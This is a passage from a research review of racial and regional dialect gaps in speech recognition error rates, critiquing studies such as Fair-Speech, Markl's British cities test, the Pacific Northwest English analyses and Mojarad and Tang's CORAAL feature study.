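| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.59% | 26.25% | 15.3 |
| Whisper-small | 18.57% | 10.48% | 8.1 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.42% | 9.85% | 2.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.01% | 3.00% | 8.0 |
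| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.65% | 4.90% | 6.8 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.41% | 9.96% | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.09% | 7.57% | 4.5 |

For eight of the systems, the 95% confidence intervals for Black and white speakers didn't overlap. They overlapped only for Whisper-large-v3, at 9.61% to 10.81% for Black speakers and 8.21% to 10.64% for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that making Whisper larger narrowed the gap.

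The white speakers' error rate makes that doubtful. Whisper-large-v3 did worse on them than on any other group except Black speakers, and its WER for Asian speakers was only 3.3%. Veliche and colleagues had also tested Whisper-small on Fair-Speech and got a WER of 4.5% for white speakers, less than half the 10.5% in the newer benchmark. The two results for Black speakers were much closer, at 17.0% and 18.6%. Something about the newer test may have raised the white speakers' rate. Most of their errors with Whisper-large-v3 were missing or wrong words, not added ones. This is only a guess, but cut-off recordings could produce that pattern, since Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time and some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute.

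The white speakers' high error rates also affect the conclusion about LLMs. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that LLMs make racial gaps worse, because the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates was 2.3 to 3.7 in the LLM systems and 3.1 to 4.0 in Whisper. But if one divides the Black speakers' error rate by the white speakers' rate, the Whisper systems look fairer, at 1.1 to 1.8, compared with 1.3 to 3.7 for the LLM systems. Neither comparison can establish whether LLMs make racial gaps worse until someone explains why the white speakers' error rates are so high.

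The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. They treat all the recordings as independent, although each person supplied about 45 of them. Veliche and colleagues dealt with this for one of Meta's own systems by using a regression that gave each speaker a separate baseline:

log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + speaker effect

They estimated that the error rate for white speakers was 0.51 times that for Black speakers (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.57). The system's raw error rates were much closer, at 4.0% and 4.9%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

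Error rates also depend on chance in training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one system six times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training recordings. The WER for Black speakers on Fair-Speech varied by 4.68 points between runs. The size of the gap in any single system is therefore uncertain, and is weaker evidence than the fact that all nine systems did worst on Black speakers.

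The April benchmark also tested the effect of degrading every speaker's audio. With added noise as loud as the speech, the overall WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 4.7% to 7.4%, and Whisper-large-v3's rose from 7.8% to 12.1%. An echo that took a second to die away added less than one point to either. These increases are much smaller than the 27-point difference between the Princeville tapes and the film. However, artificial noise isn't the same as a worn cassette, and bad audio may affect relaxed conversation more than short commands.

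Loud noise reduced the ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups in most of the systems. That doesn't mean noise makes the systems fairer, because the ratio can fall while the gap grows. If two groups' error rates rise from 3% and 9% to 10% and 20%, the ratio falls from three to two, but the gap grows from 6 percentage points to 10.

### What Fair-Speech leaves open

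Ginjala and colleagues say that all Fair-Speech participants read the same sentences, and conclude that vocabulary can't explain the differences in error rates. But according to Veliche and colleagues, who collected the data, the participants chose their own words. Some people may have asked for songs or named friends that were harder to transcribe, so a gap on Fair-Speech isn't necessarily due to pronunciation.

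Fair-Speech also doesn't record where in the country people come from. Its "geographic variation" category contains only three income bands (up to $50,000 a year, $50,000 to $100,000, and more than $100,000). This means nobody can check whether the Black and white participants came from the same regions, so regional dialect could still explain some of the gap.

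## Does regional dialect alone raise error rates?

If regional dialect caused much of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020, ASR systems should also make more errors on some regional accents in tests that don't compare races. Most of the relevant tests come from Britain and Ireland. Several found this effect, but its size depends heavily on the accent and the system.

### How Newcastle speech leads to errors

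Newcastle, in north-east England, has a well-known dialect called Geordie. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) studied how software transcribes spontaneous speech from the area. They tried four systems on a tenth of the recordings, dropped two that had high error rates, and compared the other two on more recordings before choosing Rev AI, a commercial service. Its average word error rate was 31.95%, even with the language set to UK English.

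That figure doesn't show how much the dialect raises the error rate, because the study has no speakers from other regions and relaxed conversation is hard to transcribe in any accent. The errors are more informative. Two phoneticians listened to recordings of 83 speakers, compared Rev AI's output with human transcripts, and sorted 3,005 errors by likely cause.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
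|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8% | "failed" became "field" |
| Vocabulary and place names | 19.6% | errors on "aye" (yes) and "bairn" (child) |
| Dialect form replaced by a standard one | 9.8% | "me life" became "my life" |
| Grammar | 7.8% | "me father" became "before" |
| Missing final "-s" | 1.3% | "flats" became "flat" |
| Spelling | 0.7% | "maths" became "math" |

The phoneticians left out errors caused by noise or overlapping speech, and any they couldn't confidently link to a feature of the speech. Pronunciation therefore caused 60.8% of the errors they classified, not of all Rev AI's errors. A few common words can also account for many errors. "Aye" alone accounts for roughly 200, nearly as many as the whole grammar category.

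The vowel in "say" shows how an accent can cause a transcription error. In standard southern English, this vowel glides towards "ee". Some Newcastle speakers hold a single steady vowel instead, and others start near "ee" and drift towards "uh". Rev AI transcribed "say" as "see", or "saying" as "seeing", 36 times.

To check that the accent was responsible, Serditova and Tang picked 12 speakers with low, average and high numbers of errors on this vowel and the one in "goat". They measured the vowels' formants, resonant frequencies that change as the tongue moves, so they stay flat in a steady vowel and rise or fall in a gliding one. An older woman with only one error had clear glides, much like those of a southern speaker. A man with 15 errors and a woman with 12 had short glides, or glides that moved towards "uh".

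These examples support the explanation, but they are not a statistical test. The researchers did not divide each person's error count by how often that person used the vowels, so people who talked more had more chances for errors. The man and woman with the most errors were also in the same recording, so poor audio could have affected both.

Error counts also varied by gender, age and class within the city, but Serditova and Tang found no statistically significant overall effect of any of the three. Men accounted for 57.4% of the classified errors and women for 42.6%. People aged 16 to 20 and over 60 had more errors than those in between, and working-class speakers had more than middle-class speakers. The clearest difference was in vocabulary, where their model predicted about nine errors for a man and five for a woman. The researchers think this is because the men used more local words,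 such as "canny" (good) and "nowt" (nothing). But the model didn't account for how much each person said, so the men may have had more errors because they talked more.

### The same story in nine cities

Comparing regions is easier when everyone says the same words. In *Language variation and algorithmic bias*, Markl (2022) used recordings from around 2000 of 102 speakers, all aged 16, from nine cities in Britain and Ireland. Each speaker read the same two paragraphs of *Cinderella*. Markl ran the recordings through the British English versions of Amazon's and Google's speech recognition services, then used regression to compare the cities while adjusting for gender and speaking speed.

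Amazon's WER was lowest for the Cambridge teenagers, at an estimated value of about 11%. The table shows how much higher it was for the other cities.

| City | Percentage points above Cambridge | Statistically significant, according to Markl |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 1.18 | No |
| Leeds | 1.43 | No |
| Cardiff (speakers bilingual in Welsh) | 4.45 | No |
| London (speakers of Caribbean descent) | 4.80 | No |
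| Newcastle | 5.25 | Yes |
| Liverpool | 6.00 | Yes |
| Bradford (speakers bilingual in Punjabi) | 8.84 | Yes |
| Belfast | 9.03 | Yes |

The results from Newcastle, Liverpool and Belfast are the best evidence for a regional effect. The Bradford result is harder to interpret because the speakers there also knew Punjabi. A general West Yorkshire accent probably doesn't explain it, since Amazon's system did almost as well in Leeds, which is next to Bradford, as in Cambridge.

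Since everyone read the same text, vocabulary and grammar can't explain the differences. Some errors also match known features of the accents. Many people in Belfast pronounce "hair" like "her", and the systems transcribed "hair" as "her" for several of the Belfast teenagers.

Recording conditions may still have contributed. Markl says that the speakers attended the same school, which presumably means one school in each city. If all the Belfast teenagers read the story in the same echoing classroom, the echo would raise Belfast's error rate and look like an effect of accent.

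With Google, only Belfast had a significantly higher error rate than London, by about 9 points. Google also made far more errors than Amazon overall, with an estimated WER of 35% even for the London teenagers, partly because it left out many words. One young woman from Belfast had a WER of 9% with Amazon and 60% with Google, and 80% of Google's errors on her recording were missing words. Newcastle and Liverpool accents therefore raised error rates with Amazon but not clearly with Google, on the same recordings.

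None of the nine cities in Markl's study is in Scotland, so the study can't support claims about error rates there. It is sometimes cited for such claims anyway. Serditova and Tang, for instance, write that it found higher error rates for speakers from the North of England and Scotland.

### A British test that found no clear regional effect

A smaller experiment suggests that a strong regional accent doesn't always cause problems. In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues (2023) ran Google's service on high-quality recordings of ten men, two for each of five British accents, all giving the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions.

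| Accent | WER, first speaker | WER, second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| General Northern English | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Received Pronunciation ("the Queen's English") | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Estuary English (south-east England) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Multicultural London English | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Google did best on the two men from West Yorkshire, even though their accent has low prestige and they used many of its features. It did worse on both speakers of Received Pronunciation, the most prestigious accent in Britain. This fits Markl's results for Google, which showed no penalty for speakers from Leeds, in West Yorkshire.

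Speaking speed seemed to matter more than region. The West Yorkshire men spoke slowest, averaging 72 milliseconds per speech sound, and the man with the highest error rate spoke fastest, at 62. Markl also found that faster reading led to more errors with Google, but not with Amazon. Speed can therefore distort accent comparisons if people from one region happen to talk faster in the recordings.

Hung and colleagues also measured how often each man used accent features where he could have. The two Estuary speakers talked at about the same speed, but the one who used the features more often had a WER of 0.22, compared with 0.12 for the other. The two speakers of Multicultural London English showed the same pattern. This suggests that the strength of a person's accent can matter more than which accent it is.

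Two speakers can't represent an accent, and error rates sometimes differed more between two men from the same place than between regions. Harrington and Hughes, who tested Amazon's speech recognition service on 99 young men with southern British accents, point out that researchers have rarely studied how much accuracy varies among people with similar backgrounds. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a small regional gap reflects the accent or the particular people in the sample.

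Another way to test the regional explanation is to train a system on more speech from the region. If a lack of such speech caused the errors, the error rate should fall. Serditova and Tang cite several studies in which it did, including one that adapted Whisper to British regional dialects. But a lower error rate isn't conclusive, because the system may have learned features specific to one collection of recordings, as Whisper may have done when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on CORAAL.

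### Southern speech in the United States

The most useful evidence on the American racial gap would come from white Southerners. A high error rate among white speakers near Princeville, for example, would suggest that a Southern accent contributed to the errors in Princeville. Researchers have published little on error rates for white Southerners.

Lin and colleagues cite Rachael Tatman's 2017 study of YouTube's automatic captions as evidence that ASR makes more errors on regional dialects than on standard speech. Markl writes that early work like this found lower accuracy for Scottish English and Southern US English than for mainstream US English. But Hung and colleagues note that studies disagree about the size of these differences and sometimes about whether they exist. They give the example of a second 2017 study, in which Tatman and Kasten compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's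 Bing Speech.

Two later studies looked at Appalachia, the mountainous region that stretches from the South into Pennsylvania and beyond. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (Lai, van Hell and Lipski, 2022) compared speakers of Southern English with speakers of Midland English, a variety found further north. The WER was 59.5% for Southern speakers and 47.2% for Midland speakers.

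The researchers then tested whether a different speech rhythm could explain the Southern speakers' errors, but neither of two rhythm measures reliably predicted error rates. Speakers whose vowels were more distinct from each other tended to have fewer errors, especially among the Midland speakers.

*Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) examined vowel errors in recordings of people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading the story of Goldilocks and a standard test passage. The software misidentified more vowels for the Tennesseans. As in Newcastle, many of the errors followed from specific features of the local accent. The researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors in the Tennessee recordings to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes in which, for example, the vowel in "bait" moves towards the one in "bite".

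These two studies are the closest available tests of white Southerners, but they have two serious limitations. First, they group speakers by place, not race, although many of the speakers were probably white because Appalachia is mostly white. Second, both used DARLA, a tool for linguists that, according to Serditova and Tang, relies on an older kind of speech recognition. DARLA made almost one error for every two words even on the Midland speakers, so the gap for Southern speakers may be a different size in commercial products.

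A broader study of newer systems doesn't isolate regional dialect either. Serditova and Tang report that Jahan and colleagues (2025) tested 20 systems on four English datasets and found little consistent bias by gender or age. The study did find notable differences by birthplace, location, native language and occupation, especially between African American English and mainstream American English.

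Differences in error rates by birthplace or location can reflect native language or ethnicity as well as regional dialect. Someone born in Mexico City is more likely to speak English as a second language than someone born in Denver, and Markl found that second-language speakers had error rates about 5 points higher with Amazon and 8 points higher with Google. Within the United States, a place with many Black residents may have more AAE speakers. A difference by birthplace is good evidence for regional dialect only when the groups compared have the same native language and similar ethnic backgrounds.

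### Newer systems and Irish English

*Connecting the Dots* tested 16 systems to see whether regional error gaps are simply a fault of older software. Only one of its eight datasets, OpenSLR83, covers regional accents from Britain and Ireland. The other seven cover second-language speakers, and none of the eight covers African American English.

In OpenSLR83, Irish speakers had the highest average WER of the six accent groups, about 9 percentage points higher than southern English speakers across the 16 systems. This was the smallest average gap among the eight datasets. The largest was 26 points, between mainstream American English and Vietnamese-accented English.

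The Irish gap did tend to shrink over time. The rank correlation between a system's release date and the size of its gap was −0.75, where −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before it. The only other gap that narrowed significantly was in a set of scripted recordings by second-language speakers, and even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech there had a gap of 10 points.

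After narrowing, the Irish gap grew with each of the last three releases and returned to 9.2 points with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, which came out in November 2025. Its WER on Irish speech was 5.7 points higher than that of Google's Chirp 3, released a month earlier. In one sentence, Omnilingual transcribed "violence" as "flylence". These results show that a newer system doesn't always have a smaller gap, but they don't necessarily mean that products built mainly for English have got worse, because Meta designed Omnilingual to cover more than 1,600 languages.

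The Irish gap may also be smaller than it appears. The researchers used 100 recordings for each of the other accents, half from women, but only 50 for Irish English, all from men. Men had higher error rates than women in the 2020 American study and in Markl's results for Amazon, so some of the 9 points may reflect gender rather than accent. Serditova and Tang also cite a test on another collection in which Whisper and a leading commercial system did reasonably well on Irish English.

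Progress may be uneven partly because developers rarely check how their systems perform across accents. *Connecting the Dots* counted 61 benchmark tests in the developers' own reports on these systems, and only 12 deliberately included a variety of accents. A developer who tests mainly on standard American speech could release a system without noticing that it does worse on Irish speakers.

### Could region explain the American racial gap?

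The Appalachian figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the racial gap region could explain. If a Southern accent raised WER on the commercial systems in the 2020 study by the same 12 points as on DARLA, white Southerners would have a rate of 0.31, compared with the study's average of 0.19 for white Californians. Region could then account for about three-quarters of the 16-point racial gap.

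But DARLA made far more errors overall, so comparing proportions may make more sense. Its error rate was about 26% higher for Southern speakers than for Midland speakers. Raising 0.19 by 26% gives 0.24, an increase of 5 points, which would leave 11 points of the racial gap unexplained. Both methods are reasonable but give very different answers, so we can't tell from the Appalachian results how much region matters.

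Both calculations also assume that all the Black speakers in the 2020 study had the same disadvantage as Southern Appalachians. But thirteen of them lived in western New York, and the systems transcribed them nearly as accurately as they transcribed white Californians. On the other hand, the comparison group in Appalachia spoke Midland English. If commercial systems make more errors on Midland English than on Californian English, the calculations would underestimate the effect of a Southern accent.

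Even an accurate error rate for white Southerners would not fully separate the effects of region and race, because Black and white neighbours may have different accents, as Labov found in Philadelphia. For example, the Southern Vowel Shift might cause many errors for white residents of eastern North Carolina but be uncommon among Black residents of Princeville. The two groups could then have similar error rates for different reasons.

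The British studies are even less useful for estimating the American gap. They establish that an accent can cause errors in comparisons that aren't between races, which makes the regional explanation plausible. But the effect ranged from almost nothing in Leeds to 9 points in Belfast with a single system, so these results can't be used to estimate how many errors a North Carolina accent causes. That requires recordings of Black and white speakers from the same American region.

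## Does a gap remain among speakers from the same region?

Koenecke and colleagues hoped that later studies would compare Black and white speakers from one region. The Pacific Northwest English corpus (PNWE) makes this possible. Linguists at the University of Washington recorded conversations and reading tasks with several ethnic groups in Washington State, all native English speakers who had lived in the region for a long time. Because the speakers share a region and a single research group recorded them, a gap in this corpus can't come from comparing Easterners with Californians, or one project's recordings with another's.

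Two studies have tested commercial systems on Pacific Northwest English, and both found more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers on average. However, both seem to have used the same three Black speakers, so their results aren't independent.

### Microsoft's system

*Uneven success* (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022) tested Microsoft's speech recognition service on Black, white, Yakama and ChicanX speakers. The Yakama are a Native American people from central Washington, and ChicanX is the researchers' term for Mexican Americans. The service had higher error rates for the speakers of colour than for the white speakers.

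Wassink (2021), in a talk also called *Uneven success*, described how the comparison worked. The 16 speakers chatted freely, read a fable aloud and played word games, such as explaining the difference between a sack and a bag. The researchers checked Microsoft's transcripts against the recordings and sorted the errors by type. For example, they put "pin" for "pen" under a known vowel merger, and "topless" for Toppenish, a town in Washington, under proper names.

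They reported the number of coded errors per 100 words, which isn't the same as a WER.

| Group | Speakers | Words | Coded errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 19,142 | 1.6 |
| Black | 3 | 22,773 | 3.6 |
| Yakama | 6 | 22,695 | 6.3 |
| ChicanX | 3 | 9,174 | 6.6 |

If Microsoft's system did badly on Washington accents in general, the white speakers should have had high error rates too. But the Yakama Nation's land is across the Cascade mountains from Seattle, so if the white speakers came from Seattle, part of the difference in error rates between them and the Yakama speakers could still be regional.

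The Black speakers' rate was more than twice the white speakers' rate, but Wassink lists only the differences between white and Yakama speakers and between white and ChicanX speakers as statistically significant. The test's degrees of freedom imply 792 data points from only 16 speakers, so it must have treated many measurements of the same people as independent, which makes even these two results less certain than they look.

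It's also unclear how much of the gap came from dialect. Wassink and colleagues estimated in their published work that dialect features of pronunciation account for 20% of the errors across all groups, down from about 26% in the talk. In the talk, specific dialect features, such as the merger of "pen" and "pin", accounted for about 7% of the errors for Black speakers and 1% for white speakers.

The groups differed more in errors that the researchers labelled "no code", such as "changing" for "digging". These made up 22% of the errors for Black speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 20% for ChicanX speakers, but 1% for white speakers. If the rates in the table include every type of error, "no code" errors account for about 0.8 of the 2.0 extra errors per 100 words for Black speakers, and the specific dialect features account for about 0.2. The "no code" errors could come from dialect features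 that weren't on the researchers' list, or from noise or fast speech.

### Four other companies' systems

For a master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, Scott (2023) tested systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on PNWE recordings in July and August 2022. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same results, so it describes software from 2022 even though it appeared at a conference in May 2026.

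| System | WER, white speakers | WER, Black speakers | WER, Yakama speakers | WER, ChicanX speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The gap between Black and white speakers was 10 percentage points with Apple and Google, 2 with Amazon and zero with IBM, although Scott and colleagues write that the gaps were consistent across systems. IBM's WER was still 14 points higher for ChicanX speakers than for white speakers. The thesis also includes an older IBM model, which had a WER of 26% for Black speakers and 22% for white speakers.

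The comparison between Black and white speakers is the fairest in the table because, as Scott notes, both groups read the same list of words. The ChicanX and Yakama speakers read a different list, and one Yakama speaker read only about 150 of its roughly 750 words.

The paper and the thesis differ on who the speakers were and what they read. According to the paper, there were four speakers from each group, and the researchers used only word lists. The thesis lists three Black, four white, four ChicanX and five Yakama speakers, who also read a short passage. The paper's own table of pronunciation features uses the thesis's speaker counts. The paper also gives inconsistent ages, with the four Black speakers aged 23 to 64 but all the Black speakers in the corpus aged 35 to 72.

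The thesis's description fits the results better. The paper reports that Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the Black speakers. Dividing this by the thesis's count of 7,719 words gives 24%, the same as the published rate. The same calculation gives other rates for Black and white speakers that are within about a percentage point of the published ones.

The Black–white gap therefore probably comes from comparing three Black speakers with four white speakers. Scott and colleagues report that the differences between ethnic groups were highly significant (p < 0.001), using a statistical model that gave each speaker a separate baseline. But even if all three Black speakers had higher error rates than all four white speakers, that would happen by chance once in 35 times if race made no difference. The paper doesn't give error rates for individual speakers, so readers can't tell whether the groups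 were separated that completely. One person who mumbled or spoke quickly could have produced much of the gap.

Adding the rest of the corpus wouldn't help much, because only five of its 112 speakers are Black. Detecting a five-point gap could take about 140 speakers per group, according to the formula Herron and colleagues give.

### Did vowels cause the gap?

Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation drives the gap, and they single out two vowel features. One is pronouncing "cot" and "caught" with different vowels, which linguists call resistance to the low-back merger. Many people in the western United States pronounce the two words alike. The other is pronouncing "pen" like "pin". The researchers counted how often each feature occurred in words that a system got wrong.

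The counts are far too small to support their conclusion. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on Black speakers, six occurred where a speaker used the separate "caught" vowel, four where a speaker merged "pen" and "pin", and three where a speaker dropped a consonant from a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". If the system had been as accurate on the Black speakers as on the white speakers, it would have made about 730 fewer errors. Thirteen errors can't account for that difference, even if dialect caused all of them.

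The "caught" vowel also barely distinguishes the two groups. Black speakers used it an average of 4.3 times each and white speakers 4.0 times.

The paper's main example of this feature, a system transcribing "caught" as "cot", doesn't make sense either, because one would expect that mistake if the speaker had merged the vowels. In any case, Scott explains in the thesis that the scoring treated "caught" and "cot" as homophones, so this substitution didn't count as an error. The thesis's list of errors includes "cut", "talk" and "Scott" for "caught", but not "cot".

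Pronunciation could still be the cause despite these problems. Scott looked for ten AAE features and found only four in the recordings. One of the four was dropping a final "t" or "d" or replacing it with a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". The transcriptions show this only twice in nearly 14,000 possible places. That is surprising because the speakers said each word from the list in the phrase "write ___ today", and many Americans use a glottal stop at the end of "write". The transcriptions may therefore leave out many features that affected the systems.

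Speakers may also have used fewer dialect features because they were reading aloud. Scott lists this careful speech as a limitation and recommends repeating the test on the corpus's conversations. Wassink's talk reports that about 70% of the coded errors in the Microsoft study came from conversation, although most of the words came from conversation too.

Scott and colleagues offer another argument that pronunciation is the cause. They calculated an error rate for individual sounds by comparing the sounds speakers made with dictionary pronunciations of the words in the systems' output. This rate was 42% to 54% lower than the WER, depending on the system, and they take this as confirmation that the systems' handling of sound was the cause.

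But error rates for sounds are usually lower than error rates for words, whatever causes the errors. If a system outputs "into day" when someone says "in today", both words are wrong but all the sounds are right. The sound-based measure can also count an error in a correctly transcribed word. If someone pronounces "pen" like "pin" and the system writes "pen", the vowel counts as wrong.

### How much of the 2020 gap was regional?

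The average error gap was 16 percentage points between Black Easterners and white Californians in the 2020 study, but only about 5 points among Washingtonians. The difference of about 11 points is not a reliable estimate of the effect of region, because the tasks, systems and speakers also differed between the studies.

The 2020 study used relaxed interviews, while Scott had speakers read aloud. Careful reading probably reduces the number of AAE features, which would make the gap smaller. The word lists also gave systems almost no context for guessing the missing word in "write ___ today." Scott found more errors on the lists than on the reading passage. A task that is hard for reasons unrelated to dialect can produce high error rates for everyone but only a small gap between groups.

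The older IBM model provides a partial check on whether newer software explains the smaller gap in Washington. Scott included it because it was the kind of IBM model available to Koenecke and colleagues. When they compared Black and white speakers saying identical phrases, IBM's WER was 21% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, a gap of 11 points. The older model's gap in Washington was 4 points, so newer software probably isn't the only reason the gap was smaller. But the model's WER for white speakers in Washington was 22%, more than twice as high as on the 2020 phrases. The two tests were clearly not equally difficult, so the 7-point difference between the gaps can't be attributed to region.

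The Black speakers in Washington may also have used less AAE than those in the 2020 study. Koenecke and colleagues' 13 Rochester speakers used few AAE features, and their median error rate was only two to five points higher than the white Californians'. A gap of about five points can therefore appear whether or not the speakers share a region. Without dialect density scores for the Washington speakers, we can't tell whether their gap was small because they shared a region with the white speakers or because they used little AAE.

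The Microsoft study shows how much the answer depends on the test. Its Black speakers' rate of coded errors was 2.3 times its white speakers' rate, while the ratio for WER in the 2020 study was 1.8. A reader comparing these ratios could conclude that region explained none of the 2020 gap, but Scott's results from apparently the same Black speakers seem to suggest that it explained most of it. Neither calculation is sound, because coded errors and WER measure different things.

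### Comparisons across the United States

Researchers can also recruit Black and white speakers from many regions and adjust for where they live, as long as the two groups' regions overlap. *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared YouTube's automatic captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four varieties of American English. YouTube's error rates differed significantly by race and by dialect, and were lowest for white speakers and for speakers of General American, the accent often treated as standard. The differences in Bing's error rates weren't statistically significant.

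The racial groups in this study overlapped too little by region to separate the effects of race and region. Most of the Black speakers came from Alabama, and none came from California. The General American speakers were voice professionals, such as actors and voice coaches, whose race wasn't recorded. A low error rate for that group could therefore reflect trained, careful speech as well as accent.

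According to Scott, both systems that Tatman and Kasten tested did worst on Californian English, even though the test also included Southern speech. If the systems in the 2020 study also did worse on Californians than on Easterners, the regional difference would have made the racial gap look smaller than it was. Tatman and Kasten had only a few speakers of each variety, so their results are not good evidence that region narrowed the gap, but they are a reason not to assume that region widened it.

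The audio company Sonos ran a larger test. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of music requests that people across the United States read aloud. For a comparison by race, the researchers recruited 50 white and 48 Black speakers, with roughly the same mix of regions as the rest of the dataset. Each speaker recorded about 150 requests in clean conditions, close to the microphone.

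The researchers adapted a speech recognition model to this task by training it further on other speakers in the dataset. They then passed its transcripts to a second model that identified what the person wanted. A request counted as understood only if the second model identified both the action, such as playing music, and every detail, such as the artist and the song. Unlike WER, this measure may be unaffected by a missing "the", but one wrong word in a song title makes the whole request fail.

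The odds that the system understood a request, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, were 1.59 times as high for white speakers as for Black speakers. At that ratio, if the system had understood 89% of Black speakers' requests, which was its average for all speakers, it would have understood about 93% of white speakers' requests.

Region had little effect among native speakers in the full dataset. Sekkat and colleagues divided them into six regional groups, including Southern, Western and New England. In each group, the odds of being understood were about three times those for non-native speakers from Asia. The system's training recordings included speakers from all six regions. This suggests that training on a range of regional accents doesn't by itself remove a racial gap, although music requests are much simpler than conversation.

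Sekkat and colleagues also tested whether region, age or gender could explain the racial gap and found no evidence that any of them did. But they called a factor a confounder only if adjusting for it changed whether a difference was statistically significant. By that standard, region could account for half of a large gap and not count as a confounder if the other half remained significant.

The statistical significance is uncertain too, because the researchers modeled roughly 15,000 requests from 98 people as independent. They did not give each speaker a separate baseline because they thought doing so would complicate the analysis for little benefit. But they found that the system understood some people much less often than others in the same demographic group, and a few such people could noticeably affect the average for a group of about 50.

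Even so, with 48 Black speakers instead of three, this is better evidence than the Washington studies that a racial gap can remain when both groups come from a similar range of places. It is weaker evidence about Black and white neighbours because the regions are so broad. A Black speaker from Atlanta and a white speaker from the mountains of Tennessee could both count as Southern but may have quite different regional accents.

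## Which speech features cause the errors, and are they regional or ethnic?

Koenecke and colleagues' strongest reason for attributing the errors to AAE was that speech recognizers made more errors on speakers who used more AAE features. But their measure of AAE use, dialect density, counts every feature equally, so to judge this evidence we need to know how many errors each feature causes and who uses it.

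### A shortened word and a missing word

Mojarad and Tang compared two features in their 2026 study. One is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the last consonant of a group, as in "tes'" for "test" or "col'" for "cold". The other is the null copula, in which a speaker leaves out "is" or "are", as in "she happy" or "they walking too fast".

The study used 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from all eight parts of CORAAL. An utterance is a stretch of speech between two pauses, so it may be only part of a sentence. To determine whether a speaker had pronounced a consonant cluster in full, alignment software matched the audio to either the full or the shortened version of the word. Missing copulas were easier to find, because CORAAL's transcribers write "she happy" when the speaker says it that way.

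The researchers then ran five freely available systems. Two were built with Kaldi, a toolkit for systems with separate acoustic and language models. Two were versions of wav2vec 2.0, run without a language model. The fifth was Whisper tiny.en, the smallest English version of Whisper. For each system, they estimated how much higher the WER was when an utterance contained one of the features. They gave each speaker a separate baseline and adjusted for age and gender.

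| System | Overall WER | Extra WER with a missing "is" or "are" (points) | Extra WER with a reduced cluster (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny.en | 28.5% | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training audio | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training audio | 56.4% | 9.7 | 1.3 |

The missing copula had a large effect in every system. Cluster reduction had a small effect, and the table may overstate how reliable that effect is, because an utterance with three clusters was counted three times. With each utterance counted once, the effect was still statistically significant only in wav2vec 2.0 large, at 2.9 points.

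Cluster reduction mostly caused errors in the word that contained the cluster. The odds that a system transcribed that word exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the cluster in full. Some of the errors were arguably accurate records of the pronunciation, though. Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" when someone said "tes'", which counts as an error because the word is "test" in CORAAL's transcripts.

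The true effect of cluster reduction may be larger than these estimates, because it is hard to tell whether someone has dropped the consonant. Two people coded the same 2,714 clusters and agreed on only 60% of them, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The software agreed with one coder 64% of the time and with the other 41%. If it mislabelled many clusters, the "full" and "reduced" groups each contained both pronunciations, which would make the difference between them look smaller.

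An earlier study got similar results, however. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0 on the Washington interviews from 1968–69. Cluster reduction raised the WER by 2.6 points, and pronouncing "walking" as "walkin'" raised it by 4.0. They then added a language model trained on CORAAL's Washington transcripts, including those in the test. This cut errors on the words in question by about a third, but cluster reduction still raised the WER by 3.1 points. An ordinary language model probably wouldn't remove the effect either, since even one trained on the test transcripts didn't.

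The 2026 study also asked whether the two features make each other worse. An error on one word can mislead a system about the next, so "she the bes'" might cause more errors than the two features would separately. The test amounts to estimating c in this equation, where each term in brackets is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't:

WER = baseline + a(reduced cluster) + b(missing copula) + c(both)

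If the features compounded each other, c would be positive. It was slightly negative in all five systems, and including it never improved the model, so the effects seem to be additive. However, the confidence intervals allow for up to about four points of compounding.

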